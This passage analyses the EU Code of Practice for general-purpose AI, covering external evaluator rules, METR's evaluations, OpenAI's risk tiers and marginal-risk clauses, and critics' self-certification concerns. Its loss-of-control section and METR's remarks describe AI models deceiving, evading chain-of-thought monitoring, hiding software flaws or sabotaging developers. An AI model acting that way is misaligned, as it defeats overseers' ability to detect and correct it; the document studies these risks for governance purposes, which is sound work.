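One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The provider must not foresee any materially different risk scenario, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The new model must also have no other known difference that would materially raise the risk. A new flagship that outperforms its predecessor would normally fail this test, so the exception is mainly useful for smaller or cheaper models.

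Signatories have some discretion, however, in choosing the reference model. It can be any model on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, even one never assessed under the Code, provided that the Signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. It can also be a newer model that has completed the full assessment. Appendix 2 does not expressly stop a Signatory from comparing each new model with the one before it, so a series of minor increases in risk could add up to a large one. Ignoring that accumulated increase, however, would be hard to reconcile with the duty to include a wide safety margin in the comparison.

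The other exception applies if the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have started its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it still fails to appoint one, it may rely on its own tests alone, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must also justify its use of the exception in the Model Report.

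A provider that appoints an evaluator chooses which one, and must explain the choice using the qualification criteria. Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, and they must handle information securely. The provider must give them adequate access, information and time, on the same terms as its internal teams. It may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without their permission, which makes it harder to learn the test questions and train its model to pass.

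### How many evaluators there are, and who pays them

Nobody has published a list of organisations that meet these criteria. The European Commission counted more than 70 organisations at its first workshop on model evaluations in December 2024, but the network that grew out of it includes businesses and public bodies as well as research institutions. The Commission selected 20 for a more specialised workshop in July 2026.

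As a rough estimate, if ten providers each released two new flagship models a year, the four specified risks would call for 80 external evaluations. At 20 business days each, these would keep a little over seven teams busy all year. But releases tend to come close together, and a team that can test hacking ability cannot necessarily test for biological weapons. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has only about 30 staff, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that evaluators are concerned that limited money, people and time force them to choose which measures to prioritise, including in elicitation.

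The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the provider's control, protected by measures such as contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies. The definition does not specify whether a fee from the provider counts as financial dependence. A single modest fee might not disqualify an evaluator, but earning most of its income from the provider presumably would.

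METR avoids part of this problem because most of its money comes from private philanthropies. The Indian Express reports that it accepts free computing credits, but no money, from the major AI companies in exchange for helping to test their models. METR still depends on companies for access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a field without uniform rules, with a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess and potential conflicts of interest.

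For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, which is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published summary. METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carried a notice of the same review requirement.

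METR says that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that the review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The text of the Code gives some support both for and against counting such an evaluator as independent. OpenAI could argue that METR was free to reach its own conclusions and that the agreement restricted only what it could publish. A stricter reading would rest on the contractual safeguards in the definition and on Measure 7.4, under which evaluators' reports go into the Model Report in a way that leaves the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. But the same measure also protects existing confidentiality obligations, which gives OpenAI's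 argument some support.

### Access after release

The rules on publication are clearer once a model is on the market. Measure 3.5 requires a Signatory to publish its criteria for selecting independent external evaluators. The Signatory must give an "adequate number" of these evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, with the chains of thought where available. Similarly safe or safer models are exempt here too.

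The provider may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their testing or for publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the provider's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the provider may delay or block publication for at most 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

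An evaluator that finds a serious flaw after release can normally publish within about six weeks, although the model is already in use by then. Appendix 3.5 sets no such time limit for evaluators who test a model before release. A confidentiality agreement can restrict their publication for much longer, even though their findings matter most to the decision to release.

### The AI Office's work on evaluators

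The AI Office has begun to define which evaluators count as qualified and independent. At its workshop on 15 July 2026, it proposed a system for scoring evaluators on both criteria. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) had stated that the workshop would not cover the experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations under Article 92.

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which introduces the workshop report of 21 October, states that evaluators should have expertise in the risk, the skills to test for it, and freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Workshop participants gave positive feedback but raised concerns, and suggested clarifying the criteria for financial and management independence. The report expresses the AI Office's current views,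 which may change as the field develops. It does not amend the Code, but a provider would find it harder to defend choosing an evaluator that scored poorly against the criteria.

The AI Office is also considering much deeper access. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 invites proposals on "embedded evaluation" for a workshop in January 2027. An embedded evaluator is an outsider with employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. The call asks how long such access should last, who should grade the evaluators, and on what grounds a provider might redact or delay their findings. It also raises the possibility of cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators, which could keep them from becoming too close to the company.

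METR explained in its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol why it wants this access. If a future model showed far fewer signs of cheating or deception, it might have improved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to tell which in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

METR has since had something close to this at Anthropic. It spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and published its report on 5 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The investigation covered three recent models that Anthropic had not released. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that METR saw internal test scores and data on training, and interviewed the people who build the models, though its access had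 some limits.

Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which is two years of progress in one. METR estimated that by October progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The two positions may be compatible, since they refer to different months and the range is wide. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration came from AI, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

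The Code does not mention embedded evaluation, but it requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, and the AI Office says it wants expert opinions on the state of the art in embedded evaluation. If such evaluations became common among leading providers, the AI Office could argue that a Signatory needed one for some risks, even without a change to the Code. A provider could reply that a handful of cases at one or two companies do not yet set a standard, and that access through an ordinary interface is still adequate for its model.

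## What have providers done with this freedom?

The *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the Framework of OpenAI, one of the largest Signatories. It contains tiers for cyber offence, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. It does not link any tier to a test score or a safeguard. The full Framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office may contain more, and other Signatories may have chosen differently.

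### OpenAI's two sets of rules

OpenAI announced the document on 28 May 2026. It is both the company's formal safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and, under the Code, the public summary of the Framework. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider for EU purposes, and its board oversees systemic risk.

OpenAI has also kept its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy from 2023, which it says may define catastrophic risk differently and may go further than the law. The company therefore has two scales for the same model. The Preparedness Framework uses levels such as "High" and "Critical", while the document for the Code uses tiers 1 to 3.

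Unlike the Code, OpenAI's newer document puts figures on harm. It counts as systemic any foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, including the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI's staff can use these figures to judge which harms are serious enough to count, but not how much risk to accept, because the document attaches no probability to them. A one in ten chance of 60 deaths and a one in a million chance of the same harm would both fall within the definition.

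The figures also fit some risks better than others. A foreign government that used a model to swing an election might kill nobody and destroy no property. OpenAI's definition can still cover such a case because the figures are only examples, and the company lists harmful manipulation among its systemic risks. But it lists no risks beyond the four specified ones. The Code requires it to search for further risks to fundamental rights or public health, and the summary does not include the result of any such search.

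### The cyber tiers

The table shows OpenAI's three tiers for cyber offence alongside the single tier in METR's template, which no company has to follow. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Tier | What the model can do | Measurable as written? | Safeguards tied to the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 1 | Help no better than public resources, or material technical help to live attacks that use known methods | No test or score | None in the public summary |
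| OpenAI, Tier 2 | "Substantial capability uplift" to small organisations, by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | In part: testers could build such targets, but the key terms have no definition | None in the public summary |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Finding and exploiting zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal | In part: "many" has no number | None in the public summary |
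| METR's template | Solving, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours | Yes | Protection of the weights, identity checks, monitoring, training to refuse |

Tier 1 covers both models that offer nothing beyond what a search engine would find and models that assist attackers during an operation. OpenAI's examples for this tier include campaigns against several organisations and advice that helps a campaign last longer. A model could therefore become much more useful to criminals and still be in Tier 1.

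OpenAI describes the tiers as measurable thresholds, which is what Measure 4.1 requires. But the published wording would leave plenty to argue about. Suppose a model attacks 20 practice networks with ordinary defences and takes over six of them. Has it reached Tier 2? One member of staff could object that the networks were not "reasonably hardened", and another that a success rate of 30% does not amount to automating attacks. Yet 30% would be plenty for a criminal. If each attempt is independent, a gang that tries ten hospitals has a 97% chance of getting into at least one:

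1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97

A precise tier does not solve this by itself. Under METR's template, a model that solved eight-hour challenges 30% of the time would indisputably be below the tier. But the number lets outsiders see where the line is and argue that it should be lower. OpenAI's wording might be stricter or more lenient than METR's, and the public cannot tell which.

### From a test score to a decision

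OpenAI sets score levels in advance to indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, but it does not publish them. Before release, it compares the model's results on automated tests with these levels. A low score on some of these tests helps rule out that the model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. Staff then consider other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to provoke harmful behaviour and expensive third-party tests, and reach what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment".

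There is good reason not to assign a model's tier by its score alone, since the model may have seen the answers during training, or the test may be much easier than a real attack. But this also means that the threshold set in advance does not bind the company. A model can score above it and still stay in the lower tier if the people who weigh the other evidence think it should.

OpenAI's safety margin, by contrast, favours caution. The company treats the capabilities it elicits from a model in one round of testing as a minimum, because better software around the model may bring out more later. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This would be a demanding rule if applied every time. In the earlier invented example, a model that succeeded in four of ten hacking attempts would count as having reached the 50%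 tier, because ten runs are too few to rule that out. However, OpenAI gives this as an example of what it has done and does not commit to doing it in every case.

It is harder to find out what happens once a model reaches a tier. Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to describe the safeguards for each tier at a high level. A later version of METR's template (METR, 2025) marks which passages derive from the Code and which from California's law. In it, METR reads another part of Measure 1.1 as calling for the company to explain how it will meet each commitment on assessing and reducing risk. OpenAI's public summary instead gives a general rule that nearly restates Measure 4.2. The company fits its safeguards to the model's capabilities and the way it releases the model, and if the remaining risk is too high, it holds the model back until further safeguards have reduced that risk.

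OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), an account of its compliance work published on 31 July, provides some of the missing detail on cyber offence. The company's main safeguard is Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme meant to let legitimate defenders use advanced hacking functions while reducing misuse. Since early May, OpenAI has worked with EU and national cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to give them its most advanced cyber models. The account does not connect this programme to Tier 2 or Tier 3, so it is unclear whether reaching a tier obliges OpenAI to restrict access or whether the company decides separately for each model.

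In the same account, OpenAI asks for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" and flexible enough to adapt. It cites its two frameworks, published test reports and work with outside experts as evidence that its practices fit the Code. The account contains no example of a model that OpenAI delayed or changed because of the Code, and it does not mention the missing tier for harmful manipulation.

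The summary is looser than the Code on outside testers. Under the summary, OpenAI "may" seek input from external experts, who may include independent evaluators, but Appendix 3.5 of the Code generally requires independent evaluators before release. OpenAI could still meet that requirement, since a summary need not repeat every obligation, but someone who read only the summary would think outside testing was optional.

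### The other three specified risks

OpenAI's tiers for weapons are somewhat more exact than those for cyber offence. A model reaches Tier 2 when it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Tier 3 when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when, connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. Researchers could test whether a model reaches Tier 2 with an uplift study in which one group has the model and the other has only the 2021 tools, but OpenAI does not state how large a difference would count as "meaningful".

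Neither tier covers nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI reasons that a working nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge and materials that are very hard to obtain, and that nobody can study the question fully outside a classified setting. METR's template also omits both, on the grounds that radiological weapons would probably kill relatively few people and that a model cannot supply nuclear material. These are reasonable grounds for putting biology first. But the Code names all four kinds of weapon, and a provider that sets tiers for only two has no stated criterion for the other two. OpenAI could answer that the Code treats all four as a single specified risk and requires tiers only for that risk as a whole.

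Loss of control has three tiers, most of which OpenAI calls "exploratory":

- Tier 1: the model reliably completes complex tasks of several steps but falls short of human experts, and it deceives only in narrow situations when a prompt pushes it to
- Tier 2: the model does sustained, complex work about as well as an expert, and can reliably avoid detection by many kinds of test, including monitoring of its chain of thought
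- Tier 3: the model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control

Each of the upper tiers combines two abilities, skill and stealth, and the wording does not make clear whether a model needs both. A highly skilled model that made no attempt to hide anything could be in Tier 1 or Tier 2. Stealth is also hard to test for, since a model that is good at evading tests will look as if it cannot. Testers can partly get round this by instructing a model to hide a flaw in software and checking whether expert reviewers find it, and OpenAI includes the ability to hide such flaws among its examples for Tier 2. The wording for Tier 3 leans towards caution, because a failure to rule out evasion is enough.

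OpenAI warns that these tiers may change substantially, except for the parts about AI self-improvement. Yet the tier descriptions contain no measure of self-improvement, such as how much a model speeds up research. METR's template has a separate tier for self-improvement. A model reaches it if it succeeds half the time on machine learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or if it makes researchers more than twice as fast. Before using such a model internally, the template requires a company to argue that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration, and to have the argument approved by both a governance board and an outside organisation.

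A numerical tier goes out of date quickly, though. METR wrote the eight-hour figure in August 2025. Less than a year later, even the lowest of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, on coding tasks that are not quite the same as machine learning projects. A company that had copied the template would probably have needed a new top tier by then. OpenAI's wording doesn't go out of date in this way, but it is unclear how to apply it when METR's estimate for a model moves from 11 hours to 71.

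In the summary's section on harmful manipulation, OpenAI refers to "this risk tier" but does not set one out. The company is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three specified risks, but does not yet claim to do so for this one. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence than testing beforehand.

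This argument has some merit. An influence operation depends on fake accounts, money and a way of reaching people, which model tests can't reveal, but a company can watch for hundreds of accounts producing the same political message. METR also left this tier blank. But Measure 4.1 has no exception for specified risks that a provider would rather handle by monitoring. A company could set a rough tier, for instance at the point where a model changes people's minds on political questions more often than a trained campaigner does. If OpenAI's full Framework has no tier either, the AI Office could find a breach on that ground alone.

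### Three decisions in 2026

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability. It released the model but restricted its strongest cyber functions. The Critical level comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the 2025 version defines it in almost the same words as Tier 3 in the company's document for the Code. If OpenAI treats the two as equivalent, Astra has reached the company's highest published cyber tier. The unreached-tier rule would then require OpenAI to define a higher tier, which the May 2026 summary does not include.

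OpenAI made the classification itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The board of its Irish subsidiary has oversight for EU purposes. The classification shows that a provider will sometimes place its own model in the highest category despite the cost and bad publicity, which is evidence against the suspicion that companies always judge their models to fall just below the threshold.

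Besides classifying the model, OpenAI had to conclude that the restrictions made the risk acceptable, and for that conclusion the incentives are reversed. Outsiders can check that the public version refuses certain requests, and can try to get round the refusals. They would find it much harder to learn how carefully OpenAI vets those who get the full functions, or how large a safety margin it applied. Under the Code, that reasoning belongs in the Model Report.

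Anthropic made a different kind of finding on 22 September. It too judged its own model, concluding that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. The negative finding matters most, because it spares Anthropic whatever precautions CB-2 calls for. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check. They would need to know that Anthropic had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities in this area, and nobody can safely publish the most informative tests in full.

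The two companies' scales do not match. Anthropic's line between CB-1 and CB-2 resembles OpenAI's line between known and novel threats, but CB-1 may not start at the same point as OpenAI's Tier 2. Martino Lena complains that the AI Office has to enforce the rules using definitions that are hard to compare and that it has little power over. Her criticism is fair based on the public documents, but the AI Office can ask each company for the tests behind its labels and compare those.

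The third decision came earlier in the year and changed the rules themselves. In February, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for dangerous capabilities, and dropped its earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. This is the most transparent of the three decisions because anyone can compare the two versions. It also shows that a voluntary promise does little to constrain a company that decides to rewrite it.

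As a Signatory, Anthropic must still follow Measure 4.2, but the measure does not fully replace the pledge. The pledge made a lack of adequate safeguards sufficient reason to stop, whereas Measure 4.2 requires Anthropic to stop only if it concludes that the remaining risk is unacceptable. Since August, the Commission has been able to ask Anthropic to defend its criteria for that conclusion.

### When a competitor has already released a risky model

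Some companies reserve the right to relax their own safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model first. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's summary for the Code contains no such marginal-risk clause.

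Suppose, for example, that the yearly chance of a crippling attack on a country's hospitals is 10%. A rival releases an unprotected hacking model, and the chance rises to 14%. A provider with a similar model calculates that releasing it without safeguards would raise the chance to 15%. The model would have added four percentage points if it had been released first, but now it would add only one. The provider therefore argues that such a small increase does not justify expensive safeguards.

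Measure 4.2 makes no exception for what competitors do, so a provider cannot use a marginal-risk clause to release a model whose risk it considers unacceptable. But it could make the same argument earlier, when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, by claiming that a one-point increase meets its criteria. The Code's wording does not clearly prevent this.

The argument has two weaknesses, even on its own terms. If five providers reason this way, each adds a small amount to a risk that none of them would have created alone. The calculation also fails if the rival withdraws its model or repairs its safeguards, because the provider's unprotected model then accounts for all four points. A provider that relied on a rival's model would therefore have to list that model's withdrawal in its Model Report, among the conditions that would invalidate its justification.

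A model whose weights anyone can download is a stronger case, because nobody can recall it. The Code accepts marginal reasoning here only for its security requirements, which, as METR's template reflects, do not apply to a model less capable than one with openly available weights. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model. The exemption concerns only theft of the weights, so the provider must still assess what its own users could do with the model.

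A provider can also build the comparison into its tier definitions, without a separate clause. OpenAI's Tier 1 for cyber offence includes help equivalent to "publicly available resources", but sets no date for those resources. As free models improve, help that exceeds those resources today could come to match them. Its Tier 2 for weapons avoids this by comparing the model with the tools of 2021. If a rival released a model that taught novices to make a known pathogen, that would not change whether OpenAI's model meets the tier.

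On 17 July 2026, at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs, the AI Office stressed that providers should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* and *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* both report this position, but they describe the clauses differently. In the first, a provider changes its approach to safety because of what competitors have released. In the second, it pushes ahead with more capable models for the same reason. The second kind of clause would permit more, since it could justify building a dangerous model as well as releasing one with weaker protection.

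The German trade publication Digital Magazin dates the AI Office's report on the meeting to 3 August and describes the conditions as strict requirements of evidence and procedure. It says a provider cannot simply point to a competitor, but must document which rival model it is comparing itself with and which checks it is keeping. These details go well beyond both of CADE's accounts and seem more like the publication's own view of what compliance would involve. Digital Magazin also reports that the AI Office has not yet settled on a method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe.

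All three accounts agree on "exceptional circumstances", and that alone limits a provider's discretion. The leading companies release new models every few months, so a clause that applied whenever a rival had something comparable would apply most of the time. An exceptional trigger has to be rarer, such as a rival releasing a model with very dangerous capabilities and almost no protection. The AI Office's position does not amend the Code, but it came about two weeks before the enforcement powers began, so a Signatory that later relied on such a clause routinely could hardly claim that it had no warning.

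### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI's summary leaves out several details that the Code requires in the full Framework or the Model Report. It does not state which tier the company's current models have reached or when OpenAI expects its models to pass that tier. Without this information, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI has defined a tier beyond its present models, or whether it moved a tier just as a model approached it. The summary also omits the score levels and the size of the safety margin. Some of this secrecy is justified, because if OpenAI published a list of its hacking tests, the answers could end up in other developers' training data, and perhaps in its own.

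This limits what independent comparisons can establish. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched companies' practices to the Code's safety and security measures in July 2025, ten months before OpenAI published its summary. A comparison based on public documents can show that a company has published no tier for manipulation, and can put pressure on the company to explain why. It cannot distinguish a company with a weak Framework from one with a strong Framework and a short summary. A company that publishes more detail also gives reviewers more to criticise, so a low rating may partly reflect openness.

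The public also learns of changes late. OpenAI promises to publish material updates to its document, with its reasons, within 30 days. If OpenAI loosened a cyber tier two weeks before releasing a model, the AI Office would normally know before the release, but independent researchers might not find out until more than two weeks after it.

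## Is the arrangement self-certification?

In EU product law, self-certification means a manufacturer checks its own product against the legal requirements and declares, on its sole responsibility, that the product meets them. Decision 768/2008/EC, which contains the model procedures for EU product laws, calls this "internal production control". The manufacturer draws up technical documentation, signs an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Nobody else has to examine the product before it goes on sale, although national authorities can ask for the documentation afterwards.

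The law usually requires riskier products to be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. A company can certify an ordinary wheelchair itself, but it needs a notified body's certificate before it can sell a pacemaker. The AI Act uses both procedures for high-risk AI systems. The provider of software that ranks job applicants checks its own compliance, while the provider of a face-recognition system may need a notified body.

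Providers of general-purpose AI models do not sign a declaration of conformity, and the models do not carry a CE mark, so the Code is not self-certification in the strict legal sense. It could still work much like self-certification, depending on who does what.

| | Self-certification | Assessment by a notified body | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The law, usually with detail from technical standards | The same | The Act and the Code set the process; the provider sets how much risk is acceptable |
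| Who tests? | The manufacturer | The notified body, or the manufacturer with the notified body checking its work | The provider, and independent external evaluators unless an exception applies |
| Who concludes that the product may go on sale? | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, but only with the notified body's certificate | The provider |
| Who reviews that conclusion? | National authorities | The notified body, then national authorities | The AI Office |
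| When? | Usually after sale, on request | Before sale | From release, when the AI Office gets access to the Model Report |

### Who makes the criticism

The best-known critics do not use the word "self-certification", although it is a convenient name for their criticism. The word does not appear in CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European branch of a digital rights organisation, or in ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, from a Dutch group whose president took part in the drafting. It is also absent from 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter to the Commission from the spring of 2025 with 16 signatories. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), from the human rights organisation WITNESS, comes closest when it objects to accountability that relies solely on "internal expertise or self-assessment".

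These critics were responding to different versions of the Code. CDT and the letter's signatories criticized the third draft, which Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates to 11 March 2025. Some of what they objected to had been removed by July. ALLAI and WITNESS wrote about the final version. The critics also overlap, since CDT signed the joint letter and WITNESS had joined a separate civil society statement in March.

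A group of members of the European Parliament also objected to the final version. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the group included Axel Voss and Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They alleged that the Commission had allowed weaker rules on assessing and mitigating risk and the last-minute removal of public transparency provisions. They also complained that nobody had consulted Parliament about these changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. In his own statement, Benifei was less hostile, saying that the negotiators had secured important protections for fundamental rights and that the Code's credibility now depended on enforcement by the AI Office.

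Between them, these critics make three complaints: providers set their own bar, they can avoid outside testing, and the public sees too little.

### Providers set their own bar

ALLAI puts this complaint most strongly. It objects that the tiers and acceptance criteria are "in the hands of the GPAI provider", and argues that commercial actors should not decide which risks to democracy and public safety are acceptable. It also argues more broadly that every systemic risk is unacceptable, and sees only commercial reasons for releasing a model shown to be capable of easing the development of biological weapons or evading human control.

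The broader claim is hard to reconcile with the Act. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of models they place on the market, which would make little sense if any systemic risk barred a model from sale. A dangerous ability also differs from the risk that remains after safeguards. But the narrower claim, about who should decide, does not depend on the broader one.

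Providers would have set the threshold for acceptable risk under every version of the Code that the critics discuss. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) required providers to sort risks into tiers, including at least one at which the risk would be "considered intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", but let them choose where that tier began. The third draft kept a version of this rule, and CDT welcomed it because it effectively made companies set out "red lines which should not be crossed". The final text has no such tier, which gives providers more discretion because they no longer have to say in advance which level of risk they would refuse to accept.

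Yet ALLAI welcomed the removal of the red line. It argued that the earlier drafts recommended intervention only if a model was projected to reach the unacceptable level and no effective safeguards existed, so potentially dangerous models could advance far before anyone acted. For example, if a company drew its line at a model that could help someone kill 10,000 people, it might treat a model that could help kill 500 as permitted. Under the final text, the company must conclude that the smaller risk is also acceptable and explain why.

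Both organisations have a point. A red line is easier to enforce, because a regulator only has to show that a model crossed it. But "acceptable" is a stricter standard than "not intolerable", at least on paper. Under the British nuclear limits, for example, the level at which risk counts as unacceptable is 100 times the level at which it counts as broadly acceptable. The final wording therefore requires more of providers that take it seriously, but it is also easier to interpret loosely.

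In the first draft, the drafters suggested that the Code itself could contain "if-then" rules requiring given safeguards for models with given capabilities, and they planned to use key performance indicators to measure compliance. They had abandoned the indicators by March 2025. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains none and says stakeholders should not expect any in the final version. Each Signatory now decides which capabilities trigger which safeguards, which gives it considerably more freedom than the drafters first had in mind.

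The final Code gives providers less discretion than the first draft in one respect. The first draft would have let a provider specify conditions for going ahead with a model that it would otherwise have stopped, such as "the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis". Measure 4.2 of the final text contains no such option, so a provider that finds the risk unacceptable cannot proceed by pointing to the model's economic benefits. ALLAI wants benefits to be an additional requirement, with providers having to show what public benefit a model brings as well as justify its risk.

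The main reply to the complaint is that companies must justify their criteria, a duty that Samwald and colleagues place in Measure 1.1. As the discussion of tiers showed, this duty rules out some criteria but leaves a wide range that a company could defend.

EU law also offers precedents for letting a company judge what is acceptable. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", and in most cases the provider makes that judgement. Medical device manufacturers commonly follow the international standard ISO 14971, under which they set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A pacemaker manufacturer therefore has something like the freedom that ALLAI objects to, but a notified body examines its risk management before the pacemaker goes on sale.

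The first draft contained the beginnings of such a check. It required a provider to set out "when" its decisions would have input or "require authorisation from external actors", including the AI Office. The final Measure 1.1 drops the reference to authorisation and requires only a description of "whether and, if so, by what process" outside input influences the decision. The draft's "when" suggests that external actors would be involved at least sometimes, whereas the final wording allows a provider to answer that outside input has no influence.

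The timing changed as well. The first draft required providers to send their reports to the AI Office "ahead of the decisions they pertain to". For a release planned for 1 June, the AI Office would have had the report before the company decided whether to go ahead. Under the final text, the report may arrive on 1 June itself, and the full version sometimes later. Both changes gave providers more discretion and bring the Code closer to self-certification than the first draft was.

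### Which risks the provider has to look for

A provider can also make compliance easier by leaving a risk out of its assessment. The first draft of the Code listed "large-scale discrimination" among the risks that every Signatory would treat as systemic. The third draft moved discrimination and other fundamental-rights risks to an optional list. 5Rights Foundation and its co-signatories argued in the joint letter that this replaced "risk investigation and discovery" with optional selection by companies. CDT added that the draft discouraged companies from choosing these risks, because a risk qualified only if it was specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. Discrimination against job applicants might not have qualified if older models discriminated in much the same way, even if the new model reached a hundred times as many people.

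The final text requires providers to consider risks to fundamental rights, a change that both ALLAI and WITNESS welcomed. Providers therefore have less discretion than under the third draft. They still have more than under the first, because a provider may conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk.

The critics trace some of these gaps to the companies' own policies. ALLAI argues that the Code largely formalises what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing. The joint letter points out that all but one of the industry frameworks cited in an explanation of the third draft made no meaningful attempt to address human rights or child sexual abuse material. The Commission was open about the companies' influence. IAPP reported that its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, gave as a reason to sign that the Code was "[c]o-designed by AI stakeholders" and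 "aligned with their needs".

### Outside testing has exceptions

Self-certification requires no independent test. The Code does require one in most cases, and on this point the drafters mostly reduced the provider's room.

The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". It did not define "sufficient", and the whole measure applied only "as appropriate", especially to the most severe risks. The drafters asked readers who would be an appropriate outside evaluator in such an immature industry. The third draft required providers to obtain a first external assessment before release. CDT said this strengthened the second draft, while WITNESS complained of "a retreat from default third-party evaluation" in the third. WITNESS does not say which version it was comparing that draft with, which may explain the disagreement.

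The final rule makes outside evaluation the default. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions as models "already proven comparably safe" and providers that cannot secure an evaluator. A company that skips the evaluation has to justify that under one of these exceptions, whereas under the first draft it might have argued that its own tests were sufficient.

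ALLAI objects that a company can use the first exception by declaring its model "similarly safe", even though two models with similar designs can pose different risks depending on who uses them and how. The company must also show that it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, which weakens the objection, but the company makes that judgement itself. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the rule on safer models as "a pretty broad ranging clause" and presents it as one way the Code focuses on frontier models. If so, the exception mostly covers models that are less likely to be dangerous.

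CDT and the joint letter's signatories pointed out that the third draft required outside assessors to examine only the risks the provider had identified, and did not oblige them to look for errors or omissions in the provider's list. The final text solves this problem for the four specified risks, which every provider must identify, but not for other risks. If a provider decides that its model poses no systemic risk to fundamental rights, the Code does not require an outsider to check this.

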